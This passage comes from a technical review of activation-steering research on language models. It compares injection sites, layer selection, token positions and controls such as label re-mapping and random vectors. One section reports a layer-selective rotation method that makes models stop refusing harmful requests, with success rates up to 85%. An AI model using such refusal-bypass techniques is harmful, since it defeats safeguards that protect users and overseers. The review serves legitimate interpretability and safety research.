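At α = 1.5, the answer trails off into repetitions of "like" and "no", yet its humor score is almost the same as without steering. The "passionate" example, which still had a coherence score of 91.9 at α = 1.0, shows that the safe range of α depends on the trait as well as the site.

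The coherence score also has weaknesses. Three people judged which answer in each pair was more coherent, and they agreed with the grading model 91.7% of the time. But each pair had one answer scoring above 80 and one scoring between 10 and 30, so the check is only weak evidence that the grader can tell 78 from 82, which matters for a cutoff at 80. The grading instructions also reserve a score of 100 for answers without hallucinations, so when the trait is hallucination, successful steering may lower the coherence score by definition.

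### Re-labelling the answers

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions both to compute the vector and to test it. If the desired answer was always C in the examples, the vector may mainly make the model favor the letter C rather than the answer it stood for. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by changing the labels while keeping the steering fixed.

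Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviors in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. They computed difference-in-means vectors from the residual stream using questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they kept the vector, layer, token position and strength fixed and changed what the letters meant in the test questions, for example to A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector that pushes toward "expected" should now favor A, while one that pushes toward the old letter should still favor C.

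They ran this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and repeated it with attention heads. They trained a probe on each head's output, picked the heads whose probes did best on validation data, and added a difference-in-means direction to each. The table shows how much steering changed the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to that of the answer the model was steered away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. "Letter" follows the original letters and "meaning" follows the current labels.

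| Meaning of A / B / C | Stream: letter | Stream: meaning | Heads: letter | Heads: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 7.54 | 7.54 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | 6.26 | −2.19 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | 6.28 | −3.05 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 6.27 | 0.14 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 7.34 | 1.71 |
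| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 6.35 | −0.56 |

With the original labels, the two explanations predict the same thing, so the first row can't distinguish them. In every other row, the letter effect is larger for both the stream and the heads, so steering a few selected heads doesn't avoid the problem. The effect sizes aren't comparable between the two methods, because the steering strengths differ and the head results cover only three models. Gao and colleagues dropped Llama from the head test because steering its best heads produced no gain even with the original labels, although the best probe was 78.5% accurate.

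Calling this a letter effect is a slight simplification. When A, B and C were replaced with X, Y and Z, a vector that had favored C favored Z, though more weakly, and row order didn't explain this. The letter effect remained larger on the 309 pairs of questions that a model answered correctly under all six labellings. This is evidence against the explanation that the models relied on letters because they couldn't judge the content, although their accuracy was only about 47% to 51% with three options.

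The comparison of layers is the most useful result for choosing a site. Gao and colleagues used steering vectors of equal length and measured how much they changed the probability of the target option minus that of the other. With the original labels, steering had a larger effect three quarters of the way through the model (0.305) than halfway (0.238). Their figures after re-labelling imply an average meaning effect of about 0.13 halfway through and close to zero at three quarters. A test using only the original labels would therefore have picked the later layer, where steering mostly shifted the model's preference between option letters.

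The result does not hold in every case. In the fuller test that varied labels, letters and row order together, Qwen followed meaning more than letters on NormBank and on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, ok or good, the four-model average followed meaning under all five re-labellings, though at different layers and strengths. Researchers therefore have to run the check for each model and task.

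Open-ended answers are a further check, and they can reverse the result of a multiple-choice test. Gao and colleagues re-tested the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues published for Llama 2. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no detectable increase in refusal when the model wrote freely (−0.13 on a ten-point scale, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice measure of sycophancy but raised sycophancy in free text by 1.11 points.

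### Controls

Each control below tests another explanation for a site's apparent success.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | Any push of that size would do the same |
| Reversed sign | The effect doesn't depend on which way the vector points |
| Random heads | Changing any few heads would do the same |
| Plain prompt | Asking the model would work as well |
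| Held-out prompts | The settings fit only the questions used to choose them |
| Open-ended and multiple-choice tests | The vector moves answer letters |
| Equal search budget | The site won because it had more attempts |

Some random vectors are much weaker baselines than others. Gao and colleagues identified the few directions in the stream that most affect the choice between letters. Random vectors within those directions changed the answer probabilities almost as much as the matching part of the real vector (0.091 against 0.103 on a measure of total change), while random vectors outside them scored only 0.002. But even the random vectors within those directions moved the probabilities toward the target letter by only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the real vector, so the direction of the change is worth measuring as well as its size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model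 Computes From?* (2026) adds a stricter comparison, a vector from a different task scaled to the same length.

For the reversed-sign control, Gao and colleagues flipped the sign of every vector but kept the same heads and strengths. With the original labels, the correct sign scored 14.13 higher than the reversed one on the scale of the table above. This confirms that the direction mattered, but a vector that only changes which answer letter the model favors would also pass this control.

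Izawa and colleagues compared their selected heads with random heads by removing each from the model. Setting the selected heads' output to zero sharply reduced expression of the personas specified in a system prompt, but zeroing random heads did not. A steering comparison would also need to add vectors to random sets of heads.

A plain prompt can be hard to beat. In the recycling example, the system prompt alone gave a humor score of 87.9. Steering at α = 1.0 raised that score by 3.3 points but lowered coherence by 32.7 points.

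Researchers should choose the layer, heads and strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. Torop and colleagues, for instance, split 840 power-seeking questions into 115 for computing vectors, 102 for tuning and 623 for the final test. Gao and colleagues also put all questions about the same behavior and setting in the same split, so that near-copies of a test question couldn't influence the vector.

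Testing on held-out prompts doesn't correct for searching some sites more thoroughly than others. Torop and colleagues tuned the number of heads for queries, values and head outputs, starting from five candidate numbers and refining around the best. For the sites that cover a whole layer, they tried only two options, the layer where a simple classifier worked best and all layers together. They therefore compared queries and values more fairly with head outputs than with the residual stream.

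For each model and persona, Izawa and colleagues chose the layer where steering the attention output worked best and tested every site there. For Llama that was layer 14, while their earlier tests of the residual stream used layer 16, following previous work. An equal search would use the best layer for each site and try the same number of settings at each.

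## Starting with the residual stream: layer, token position and cost

Most people who steer a model start with the residual stream, largely because it is easy. Adding one vector at one layer takes one line of code, and every later attention head and MLP receives the change. It also adds almost no computation. In a model with 8 billion parameters and a stream of 4,096 numbers, the change takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with roughly 16 billion operations for everything else. The bigger drawbacks are the search for a good layer and strength, and the side effects.

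The usual recipe developed in three steps. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the method as running two contrasting prompts through the model, subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, and adding the result at one token position. Panickssery and colleagues presented contrastive activation addition at a conference in 2024, replacing the single pair with many. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated the writing of examples in their persona vectors pipeline, where a language model writes five instructions that encourage a trait, five that discourage it and a set of questions. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations when it answers under the two kinds of instruction.

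### Im and Li's comparison of four places in a layer

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for intervening in the residual stream. Im and Li steered Llama 2 7B Chat on seven behaviors, including refusal, corrigibility and wealth-seeking, using two-choice questions. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the letter of the desired answer. In each layer, they compared difference-in-means vectors from four places: the attention output, the stream just after attention, the MLP output and the block output.

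Scores rose until about layer 13 of 32 and then fell. The block output tended to do best, but Im and Li plot this comparison without giving the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. With block-output vectors at layer 13 and a tuned strength, scores ranged from 62% for survival instinct to 88% for refusal.

This experiment compares vectors and their strengths rather than injection sites, and Im and Li describe it as a test of where to extract the vector.

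The block output's advantage may come partly from the length of its vector. By layer 13, that vector is the sum of the differences between the two groups in more than two dozen attention and MLP outputs, while the MLP-output vector is only one of those differences. If 26 outputs each contributed a difference of length 0.5 in the same direction, the block-output vector would have length 13, and the same α would shift the activations 26 times as far as it would with the MLP-output vector. Im and Li tuned α between 0.5 and 3 when they compared ways of computing the vector, but they don't say whether they tuned it separately for each location. Giving the vectors equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from direction.

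Their comparison of locations also used only multiple-choice questions, and the free-text results look quite different. For refusal, positive and negative steering produced average probabilities of 88% and 23% for the refusing letter. In free text, GPT-4 scored refusal at 10 out of 10 with positive steering and 9.6 with negative steering, although those runs used a fixed α of 1 or −1. (A theoretical argument also favors the block output, but it concerns changes that researchers train by gradient descent.)

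### Why middle layers usually work best

A vector added too early may represent something the model hasn't computed yet, while a vector added too late has few layers left to act through. Dang and Ngo (2026) illustrate the first problem in *Selective Steering*, where they measured how far harmful and harmless prompts lie along a shared direction in Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups overlapped near zero in the early layers, had opposite signs in the middle layers and moved somewhat closer together again in the late layers. Wang and colleagues' experiment illustrates the second problem, since their joy vector had no effect at the last layer.

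*Steer Like the LLM* adds evidence from ordinary prompting. The researchers ran the same response through the model with and without an instruction to show some trait, and measured how much each layer contributed to the difference. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen and colleagues had found best for steering with persona vectors was the last one with a large contribution or the one right after it. By that point, the model would have made most of the changes that an instruction causes. This correlation doesn't establish why those layers work.

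"Middle" also covers many layers, and they aren't interchangeable. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama 3 8B toward conscientiousness one layer at a time. Steering at early layers had almost no effect. Steering at layer 15 made the model more conscientious, but steering at some other layers made it less conscientious than it was unsteered. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best layer differs between concepts. Researchers who use one layer for every behavior may therefore conclude that a behavior is hard to steer when they only chose the wrong layer.

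### How to pick a layer

The most reliable way to choose a layer is to steer at each candidate layer and grade the answers on tuning prompts. With 32 layers and nine strengths, this means testing 288 settings. Robertson and colleagues instead allow 50 trials and use an optimizer that chooses each setting based on the results so far.

They also shorten the list of layers beforehand. For each pair of examples they take the difference in activations at the last prompt token, and then measure how well the differences agree:

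agreement = average of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) over all pairs i, j

Here δᵢ is the difference for example pair i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an agreement of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have an agreement of 0. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the trials needed to reach 95% of the best result by 39.8%, averaged over three model families. Robertson and colleagues use the last prompt token only to rank the layers. The vectors they add are averages over response tokens, because those steer better.

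Nguyen and colleagues rank layers without any steering runs, and their rule points nearly the opposite way. They standardize the activations, treat each difference as a point, connect all the points with the shortest possible tree of straight lines and prefer the layers where the tree is longest. One version first scales every difference to length one. The squared distance between two such points is

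‖δᵢ − δⱼ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(δᵢ, δⱼ)

so strong agreement makes the tree short. A layer that scores well on agreement would tend to score badly here.

Even so, the length-one version beat LayerNavigator, an earlier selection method that rewards separation and agreement, in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied once. The main version won seven and lost seven. The two studies may conflict because Nguyen and colleagues kept α at 1 in every layer and scored the probability of the desired answer, while Robertson and colleagues tuned α and had a model grade free text. With α fixed, a rule can do well by finding layers where that strength happens to suit the vector. Either rule may help shorten a search, but the conflict is a good reason to test the chosen layer by steering.

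### One layer, several or all of them

Choosing three layers out of 32 gives 4,960 possible combinations, so nobody tests them all. Nguyen and colleagues steered the one, two or three layers that their rule ranked highest. The table gives the average probability of the desired answer over six persona tasks, using the length-one version:

| Model | No steering | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
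|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3% | 71.8% | 77.6% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 83.6% |

Steering a second layer helped the three models on which steering had much effect, and adding a third helped only one of them. But each added layer received its own vector at α = 1, so steering more layers also made the overall intervention stronger. In Llama 3 8B, even with randomly chosen layers, results improved from 80.0% with one layer to 85.8% with three. A fair comparison would tune the strength separately for each number of layers.

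Dang and Ngo argue for steering only some layers. Their method rotates an activation toward a direction, which keeps its length the same, and does so only in layers where the averages of the two groups have opposite signs along that direction. They tested it by making models stop refusing harmful requests, and compared their selected layers with four simpler choices:

| Layers steered | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
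|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| First half | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Second half | 4% | 0% | 24% |
| All | 31% | 55% | 28% |
| Selected | 74% | 85% | 68% |

The percentages are success rates according to one of Dang and Ngo's graders. The gaps are large, but they chose the rotation angle that worked best for the selected layers and then used it for every other choice of layers. Steering all layers might have done better with a smaller angle. They also recorded activations at the normalized inputs to attention and the MLP, so their results are only indirect evidence about the residual stream.

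The evidence on lost abilities is harder to interpret. An older rotation method that steers every layer reduced Qwen2.5 3B's score on grade-school math problems from 88% to zero, while the selective method left it at 88%. But the two methods use different formulas as well as different layers. The formula matters, because when Dang and Ngo applied the older one to the selected layers, the steering success rate in that model was zero. They also compared layer choices with the formula held fixed, but that comparison doesn't include ability scores.

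*Steer Like the LLM* found a clear advantage for steering all layers. The researchers trained constant vectors to reproduce the effect of an instruction, adjusted α until the average coherence was 80, and compared trait scores:

| Model | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.3 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 96.1 |

They trained the vectors for all layers together, so each vector could account for what the others had already added. Difference-in-means vectors aren't adjusted this way. Each one already contains the differences that earlier layers produced, so adding them all at full strength counts much of the same difference more than once. Someone using difference-in-means vectors should therefore start with one layer and retune the strength whenever they add another.

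### Which tokens to steer

The usual options are to steer every token or only the response, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers both for all its methods. Steering the prompt affects the response indirectly, because response tokens attend to the altered prompt tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that steering the response also changes the generated positions directly, and the resulting words become part of the context for later ones.

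If response-only steering changes activations only at generated tokens, it leaves the first response token unsteered, because the model predicts that token from its activations at the last prompt token. On a multiple-choice question, that token may be the whole answer. In its test of instruction-following, *Steer Like the LLM* avoids this by steering every position that predicts a response token, including the last one in the prompt.

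On its persona tasks, the paper found no substantial difference between steering both the question and the response and steering only the response. The strength of the steering at each token mattered more. A constant vector shifts every token equally, while an instruction shifts some tokens more than others. The shifts from an instruction were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward the trait or away from it.

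To test whether this matters, the researchers trained a small function that sets each token's steering strength from its activation. With one steered layer and coherence at 80, the function raised the trait score from 89.0 to 98.8 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 71.6 to 83.3 in Qwen2.5 7B. When all layers were steered, the gain was less than one point in both models. Later layers may correct some of the mismatch. Just after a constant push at one layer, the activations in Llama 3.2 3B were further from those of a prompted model than they were without steering, but a few layers later they were closer.

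*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* describes a simpler way to vary the steering strength from token to token. A classifier's decision boundary separates activations with the desired behavior from those without it. One method moves only the activations on the wrong side, shifting them to a set target. Another reflects those activations across the boundary, so the ones close to it move only slightly.

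### Vectors built from heads and added to the stream

Some vectors come from attention heads even though the code adds them to the stream. Todd and colleagues introduced these function vectors in 2023 as a way to make a model perform a task, such as translation, without correct examples in the prompt. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* constructs them in four steps:

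1. Write prompts with ten worked examples, such as English words and their Spanish translations, followed by a new word.
2. Make a shuffled copy of each prompt that pairs the same answers with the wrong words.
3. Insert the outputs of individual heads from correct prompts into shuffled ones, and keep the heads that improve the answer most.
4. Average the outputs of those heads at the last token over 45 correct prompts, and project the result to the width of the stream.

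Adding this vector to a shuffled prompt can restore the right answer. The researchers asked whether it does so by recreating the activation that a correct prompt would have produced. They tested one task in Qwen and one in Llama, with 64 new prompts each, and changed only the last token of the shuffled prompt. The score is the gain in the log-probability of the right answer over an alternative, as a share of the gain in the first row:

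| Change at the last token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, from this layer on | 100% | 100% |
| Correct prompt's activation, this layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |

"Natural length" is the typical distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. The full-length vectors were 77 times that length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Copying the correct activation once did almost nothing, perhaps because later heads could still read the shuffled examples at earlier tokens. The function vector worked only when it was far larger than any change a correct prompt would cause at that point.

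The function vector's effect also disappeared when the researchers subtracted the vector from the stream a few layers later, so the early layers hadn't turned it into a lasting representation of the task. In Llama, no other direction they tested at the same length worked nearly as well. In Qwen, three other directions computed from prompts or tasks scored 61% to 67%, more than the function vector, while a random direction scored 18%. The study covers one layer and one task per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

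### Does a change in the stream disturb everything else?

The main objection to steering the residual stream, raised at the start, is that a vector added there also reaches components unrelated to the target behavior. Measuring how much damage this does requires experiments.

Im and Li measured the damage steering does on questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer. Steering lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviors, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The same method still scored best over all questions, so it must have helped considerably on the others. The vector moves every activation by the same amount, including those that needed no change. This is a problem with constant vectors, and the experiment gives no evidence that it is specific to the residual stream.

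There is also evidence that steering a few heads preserves coherence better, but the usual explanation, that it avoids disturbing the residual stream, is a conjecture. Adding a constant vector v with strength α to a head's output adds αvW_O to the stream, so in a model without extra normalization, adding αvW_O directly to the stream would produce exactly the same text. If steering head outputs this way works better, the advantage must come from the choice of vector and strength.

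Changes to the stream can also be precise. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzles in which it tracks a hidden bit through a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. The researchers flipped the bit inside the model by editing 16 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions at one token, without changing the written text. The model computed its next state from the flipped bit 80% of the time in one puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

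That precision depended on knowing which directions held the bit, in a model trained to write the bit down. In the first puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, with a push more than twice as long as the precise edit. Only 6% to 13% of the push's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the precise edit used.

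## MLP outputs and single neurons

An MLP works on one token at a time, and its output is a sum with one term per neuron:

m W_out = Σᵢ mᵢ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its row of W_out, a fixed direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Changing mᵢ therefore changes the stream along a known direction. For some neurons, researchers can also describe what activates them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 23 that responds to the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on prompts that ask for a capital. In most examples, changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

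Neurons like this made MLPs look like the place where models store facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues traced individual facts to what they called knowledge neurons, and other researchers edited facts by rewriting MLP weights, for example so that a model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Success at editing facts is weak evidence that MLPs are a good place to steer behavior, because a factual edit only has to work at tokens that concern one subject, while a disposition such as sycophancy has to change across many subjects and tokens. Intervening on MLP outputs did poorly in later comparisons on personas and sycophancy.

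### Adding to a neuron or multiplying it

Adding a constant vector to the MLP output is usually equivalent to adding it to the block output. Similarly, raising a single neuron's activation mᵢ by Δ adds Δwᵢ to the residual stream. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) adds a constant to one neuron at every token to control a model's investment bias. In a model without extra normalization, this is ordinary residual-stream steering with a vector taken from the weights instead of computed from examples.

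Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor c is different, because it adds

(c − 1) mᵢ wᵢ

to the stream. With c = 1.5, a neuron with activation 4 adds an extra 2wᵢ, while a neuron with activation 0 adds nothing. The push is strong only at tokens where the neuron was already active, which a constant vector can't achieve. This is the best argument for working inside the MLP.

If the factor is the same for every prompt, a developer can multiply wᵢ by it once and save the result in the weights, as *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does. The steering then adds no computation when the model runs, but turning it off requires restoring the original weights.

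Steering at the MLP input is less predictable. According to the blog post *pre MLP steering*, it works at many layers of Llama but hardly at all in Gemma after layer 0. The post notes that the two models use different nonlinear functions, SiLU in Llama and GELU in Gemma. They differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

### The STARS comparison of attention and "MLP" steering

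*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering*, presented at ICLR 2026, introduces a method called STARS that makes a model's answers more varied. It generates several answers in parallel and, at every token, pushes their activations apart in directions at right angles to one another. One experiment compares steering the head outputs, just before the output projection, with steering a second site. Gemma 1.1 2B wrote 20 software tests for each program, and the researchers measured how many tests were valid and what share of the program's lines at least one test ran. These are the results at a sampling temperature of 0.4:

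| Site and strength | Valid syntax | Ran without error | Lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95.40% | 1.36% | 2.33% |
| Head outputs, 0.1 | 90.43% | 1.48% | 8.44% |
| Head outputs, 0.5 | 80.31% | 4.38% | 40.03% |
| Second site, 0.1 | 90.83% | 6.55% | 32.45% |
| Second site, 0.5 | 27.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The STARS paper concludes that attention is the more robust site. But, as mentioned earlier, it calls one site the MLP output in its text and the residual stream in its table. The two locations are interchangeable only for a constant vector, and STARS's vectors depend on the location because it computes them from the activations there and scales them to those activations.

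Most of the evidence suggests that the experiment steered the residual stream. The paper's equation for a layer omits the step that adds the MLP output to the stream, so its notation doesn't distinguish between the two sites. According to its overview, the steered vectors become the input to the next layer, which describes the block output. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025), which presents a closely related method, also adds its vector to the layer's output and calls that the residual stream. This evidence doesn't prove which activation the code changed, but the experiment shouldn't count as evidence about MLP outputs.

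The collapse at strength 0.5 also has a simple explanation if the site was the stream. STARS gives each push a length of

√C × ‖H‖

where C is the strength and ‖H‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix that holds the parallel activations. If 20 runs have nearly the same activation, of length L, then ‖H‖ is about √20 × L. The push is then about 1.4L at C = 0.1 and 3.2L at C = 0.5. In the stream, this would add a vector three times as long as everything the model had accumulated for that token. At the head outputs, the same setting is three times the length of only one layer's head outputs. The result therefore doesn't show that attention tolerates an equally large disturbance better.

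The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes only two steering strengths, on a model whose tests almost never ran. The results for the second site at strength 0.1 are identical at temperatures 0.8 and 1.0. The unsteered coverage at temperature 1.0 is 0% in this comparison but 5.36% in the paper's main results.

### Scaling only the most consistent coordinates

Steering can also target a single coordinate of the MLP output, meaning one number in the vector. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that steering a whole component changes helpful and harmful coordinates together. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, they steered 32 of the 128 coordinates one at a time on yes-or-no questions. Steering the best one raised accuracy from 70.52% to 74.53%, compared with 73.70% for the whole head, while steering some others lowered it. Picking the best of 32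 favors lucky results, so the differences between coordinates support their argument better than the small gain over the whole head.

Their method, AUSteer, ranks coordinates by how consistently they differ between good and bad answers:

1. Run the model on up to 1,000 pairs, each with a good and a bad answer to the same question.
2. For each coordinate, count the share of pairs in which it is higher for the good answer, and the share in which it is lower. The larger share is its score.
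3. Keep the k coordinates with the highest scores across all layers.
4. Multiply each one by 1 + α × score if it is usually higher for good answers, or by 1 − α × score if it is usually lower.

If a coordinate is higher for the good answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs, its score is 0.9. The size of the difference doesn't count, which keeps late layers from dominating the ranking merely because their activations are larger.

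Feng and colleagues capped k at 100 and tested coordinates of the head outputs and of the MLP outputs separately. (They count 4,096 MLP units per layer in Llama 2 7B, the width of the stream, so these appear to be output coordinates rather than neurons.) The table gives average accuracy on five commonsense and math tasks:

| What the method changes | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
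| Nothing | 56.01% | 78.21% | 78.64% |
| Whole residual stream (contrastive activation addition) | 58.47% | 81.11% | 80.63% |
| Whole heads (SADI, an earlier scaling method) | 59.49% | 82.05% | 80.80% |
| Up to 100 head coordinates | 59.64% | 82.83% | 83.21% |
| Up to 100 MLP-output coordinates | 61.34% | 83.96% | 81.50% |

This is the strongest result for an MLP site, although attention heads did better in Qwen. Adding more coordinates removed the benefit. On one commonsense task, Llama 2 scored 70.8% without steering, 82.8% with fewer than 100 MLP coordinates, 77.2% with 200, and 70.8% again with 1,000.

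Feng and colleagues summarize this as "steering less achieves more", but the method makes large changes to the few coordinates it steers. The selected values of α ranged from 8 to 100. With α = 50 and a score of 0.9, the method multiplies a coordinate by 46, or by −44 if the coordinate is usually lower for good answers. The paper doesn't test whether steering for one task harms the others.

Part of the gain comes from scaling the coordinates rather than adding a fixed vector. When Feng and colleagues added a fixed vector instead in Gemma, average accuracy fell from 83.96% to 82.05%. Choosing coordinates at random instead of by rank gave 79.08%, so the ranking mattered more than the scaling.

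### One layer, 21 layers or all 36

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, scaled neurons inside the MLP instead. They used Qwen2.5 3B and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. For each subject and layer, they found the neurons with the highest average activation at the last prompt token, multiplied the top 100 by 1.5 and multiplied the next 400 by 1.2. They first tried each layer alone on validation questions, where 21 of the 36 layers improved accuracy. The best, layer 18, added 1.17 percentage points. They then changed several layers together:

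| Layers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.56% |
| The 21 layers that helped in validation | 32.92% |
| All 36 | 29.41% |

The single-layer results are weak evidence that any particular layer is a good place to intervene. The validation set was a tenth of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions, so 1.17 points is about 14 questions. If scaling had no real effect in any layer, about 18 of the 36 layers would still show a gain by chance, which is not much lower than the 21 that did.

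The 3.5-point gap between changing the selected layers and changing all layers is more informative, because Pan and colleagues measured the gain from the selected layers on questions they hadn't used to select them. Some of the gap may still come from the strength of the intervention, since they didn't reduce the factors when they changed more layers.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. With the 21 layers, accuracy rose by 5.29 points in chemistry and fell by 4.95 in philosophy. Even if a neuron activates strongly on philosophy questions, amplifying it doesn't necessarily help the model answer them.

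The full method therefore trains a small network that reads the MLP activations for each question and sets a scaling factor for every neuron. In Qwen3 8B it raised accuracy by 4.33 points, compared with 0.45 for fixed scaling. In Qwen2.5 3B it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 6.94 points, but the same network added only 0.13 on SuperGPQA, another exam of specialist knowledge, and lowered accuracy on grade-school math by 2.27. Some of what it learned was evidently specific to MMLU-Pro.

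### Neurons with several roles

Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. Scaling it for one purpose then disturbs the others. Wu and colleagues deal with this by estimating two quantities for every neuron j. The benefit gⱼ is how much a small increase in the neuron's factor raises the probability of chosen words in example answers, such as "unethical" in a refusal. The cost Fⱼ is how much the same change disturbs the model's predictions on general text. The change to each neuron's factor is then proportional to

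gⱼ / (Fⱼ + λ)

where λ is a constant that prevents extreme values. If we ignore λ, a neuron with benefit 2 and cost 4 gets a change of 0.5, while one with benefit 1 and cost 0.5 gets a change of 2. The second neuron has half the benefit but changes four times as much, because it does less else.

The cost term helped preserve the model's other abilities. Wu and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 refuse harmful requests, comparing their method with uniform scaling of the neurons with the strongest benefit gradients. Both controlled the behavior about equally well, but uniform scaling lowered the average score on three ability tests by 8.56 points, while their method lowered it by 3.56.

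On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B gave false answers 17.75% of the time. An earlier method, H-Neurons, reduced this to 0.25% but lowered ability by 17.42 points, while the new method reduced it to 0.75% and lowered ability by 0.06 points. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because Wu and colleagues report each steering method at the setting with the lowest rate of bad behavior, and H-Neurons might have lowered ability much less at a slightly weaker setting. They also took their example answers from TruthfulQA, so the result is limited evidence about false answers to other kinds of questions.

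### What it costs to find small units

A model has far more neurons or coordinates than layers, which makes the search harder. AUSteer's ranking took only about 15 minutes on one high-end GPU for all seven tasks. But with 131,072 MLP coordinates to choose from, some will look consistent by chance. Even if none were related to the task, the highest score would be about 0.57 with 1,000 pairs and about 0.8 with 50. In Gemma, 300 to 500 pairs worked about as well as 1,000.

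Tuning also risks overfitting. Feng and colleagues tuned k and α separately for each task and model, and they don't say which questions they used for the full search. But when they chose the settings on only 100 validation questions, Llama 2 averaged 61.03%, close to the 61.34% from the full search. Overfitting in this step therefore doesn't explain most of their gain.

A ranking can also miss how units interact. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) studied coordinates of head outputs in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, but the problem applies to neurons as well. They predicted the effect of changing each coordinate by multiplying a gradient by the coordinate's average change between prompts with and without worked examples. For English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, changing even some of the 16 coordinates with the best predicted effects made the right answer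 less likely, and the effect of changing one coordinate could depend on how far they had changed another in a different layer.

They therefore revised the choice of coordinates and their strengths over up to 50 steps, with several restarts. On six tasks where the answer didn't appear in the prompt, accuracy was 66% with 64 coordinates from the initial ranking and 89% with 64 revised ones. Revising the coordinates takes much more computation than averaging activations. Spreading the coordinates over several layers helped when there were fewer than 64, but a single layer was enough for 64 or more.

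Sparse autoencoder features are another kind of small unit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognizable meaning, and they can separate concepts that share a neuron. But steering with a feature usually means adding its direction to the residual stream, which changes nearly every coordinate, and trained autoencoders exist for only some models. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, a method based on these features averaged 81.86%, slightly below whole-head steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) included sparse autoencoders in AxBench, a benchmark for steering Gemma 2 toward hundreds of concepts, and found that a plain prompt beat every steering method they tested.

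## Finding the attention heads that matter

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. There are too many possible sets of 30 heads to test them all, so researchers score the heads one by one and steer those with the highest scores. Some scores, such as those from probes, measure how clearly a behavior shows in a head's output. Others measure how much the response changes when someone alters that output. The two kinds of score often rank different heads highest. In a comparison across thousands of settings, steering worked better on average with heads selected by activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, than with heads selected by probes.

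### A probe for every head

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used probes to choose heads for making Llama models more truthful. The ranking takes four steps:

1. Join each question to a true or a false answer, run the text through the model, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear classifier on four fifths of the examples to tell true answers from false ones.
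3. Rank the heads by the classifier's accuracy on the remaining fifth.
4. Add a steering vector to the outputs of the top heads (48 in the standard setup).

The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate. The method takes little compute, because one run per example records all the heads and the probes are small.
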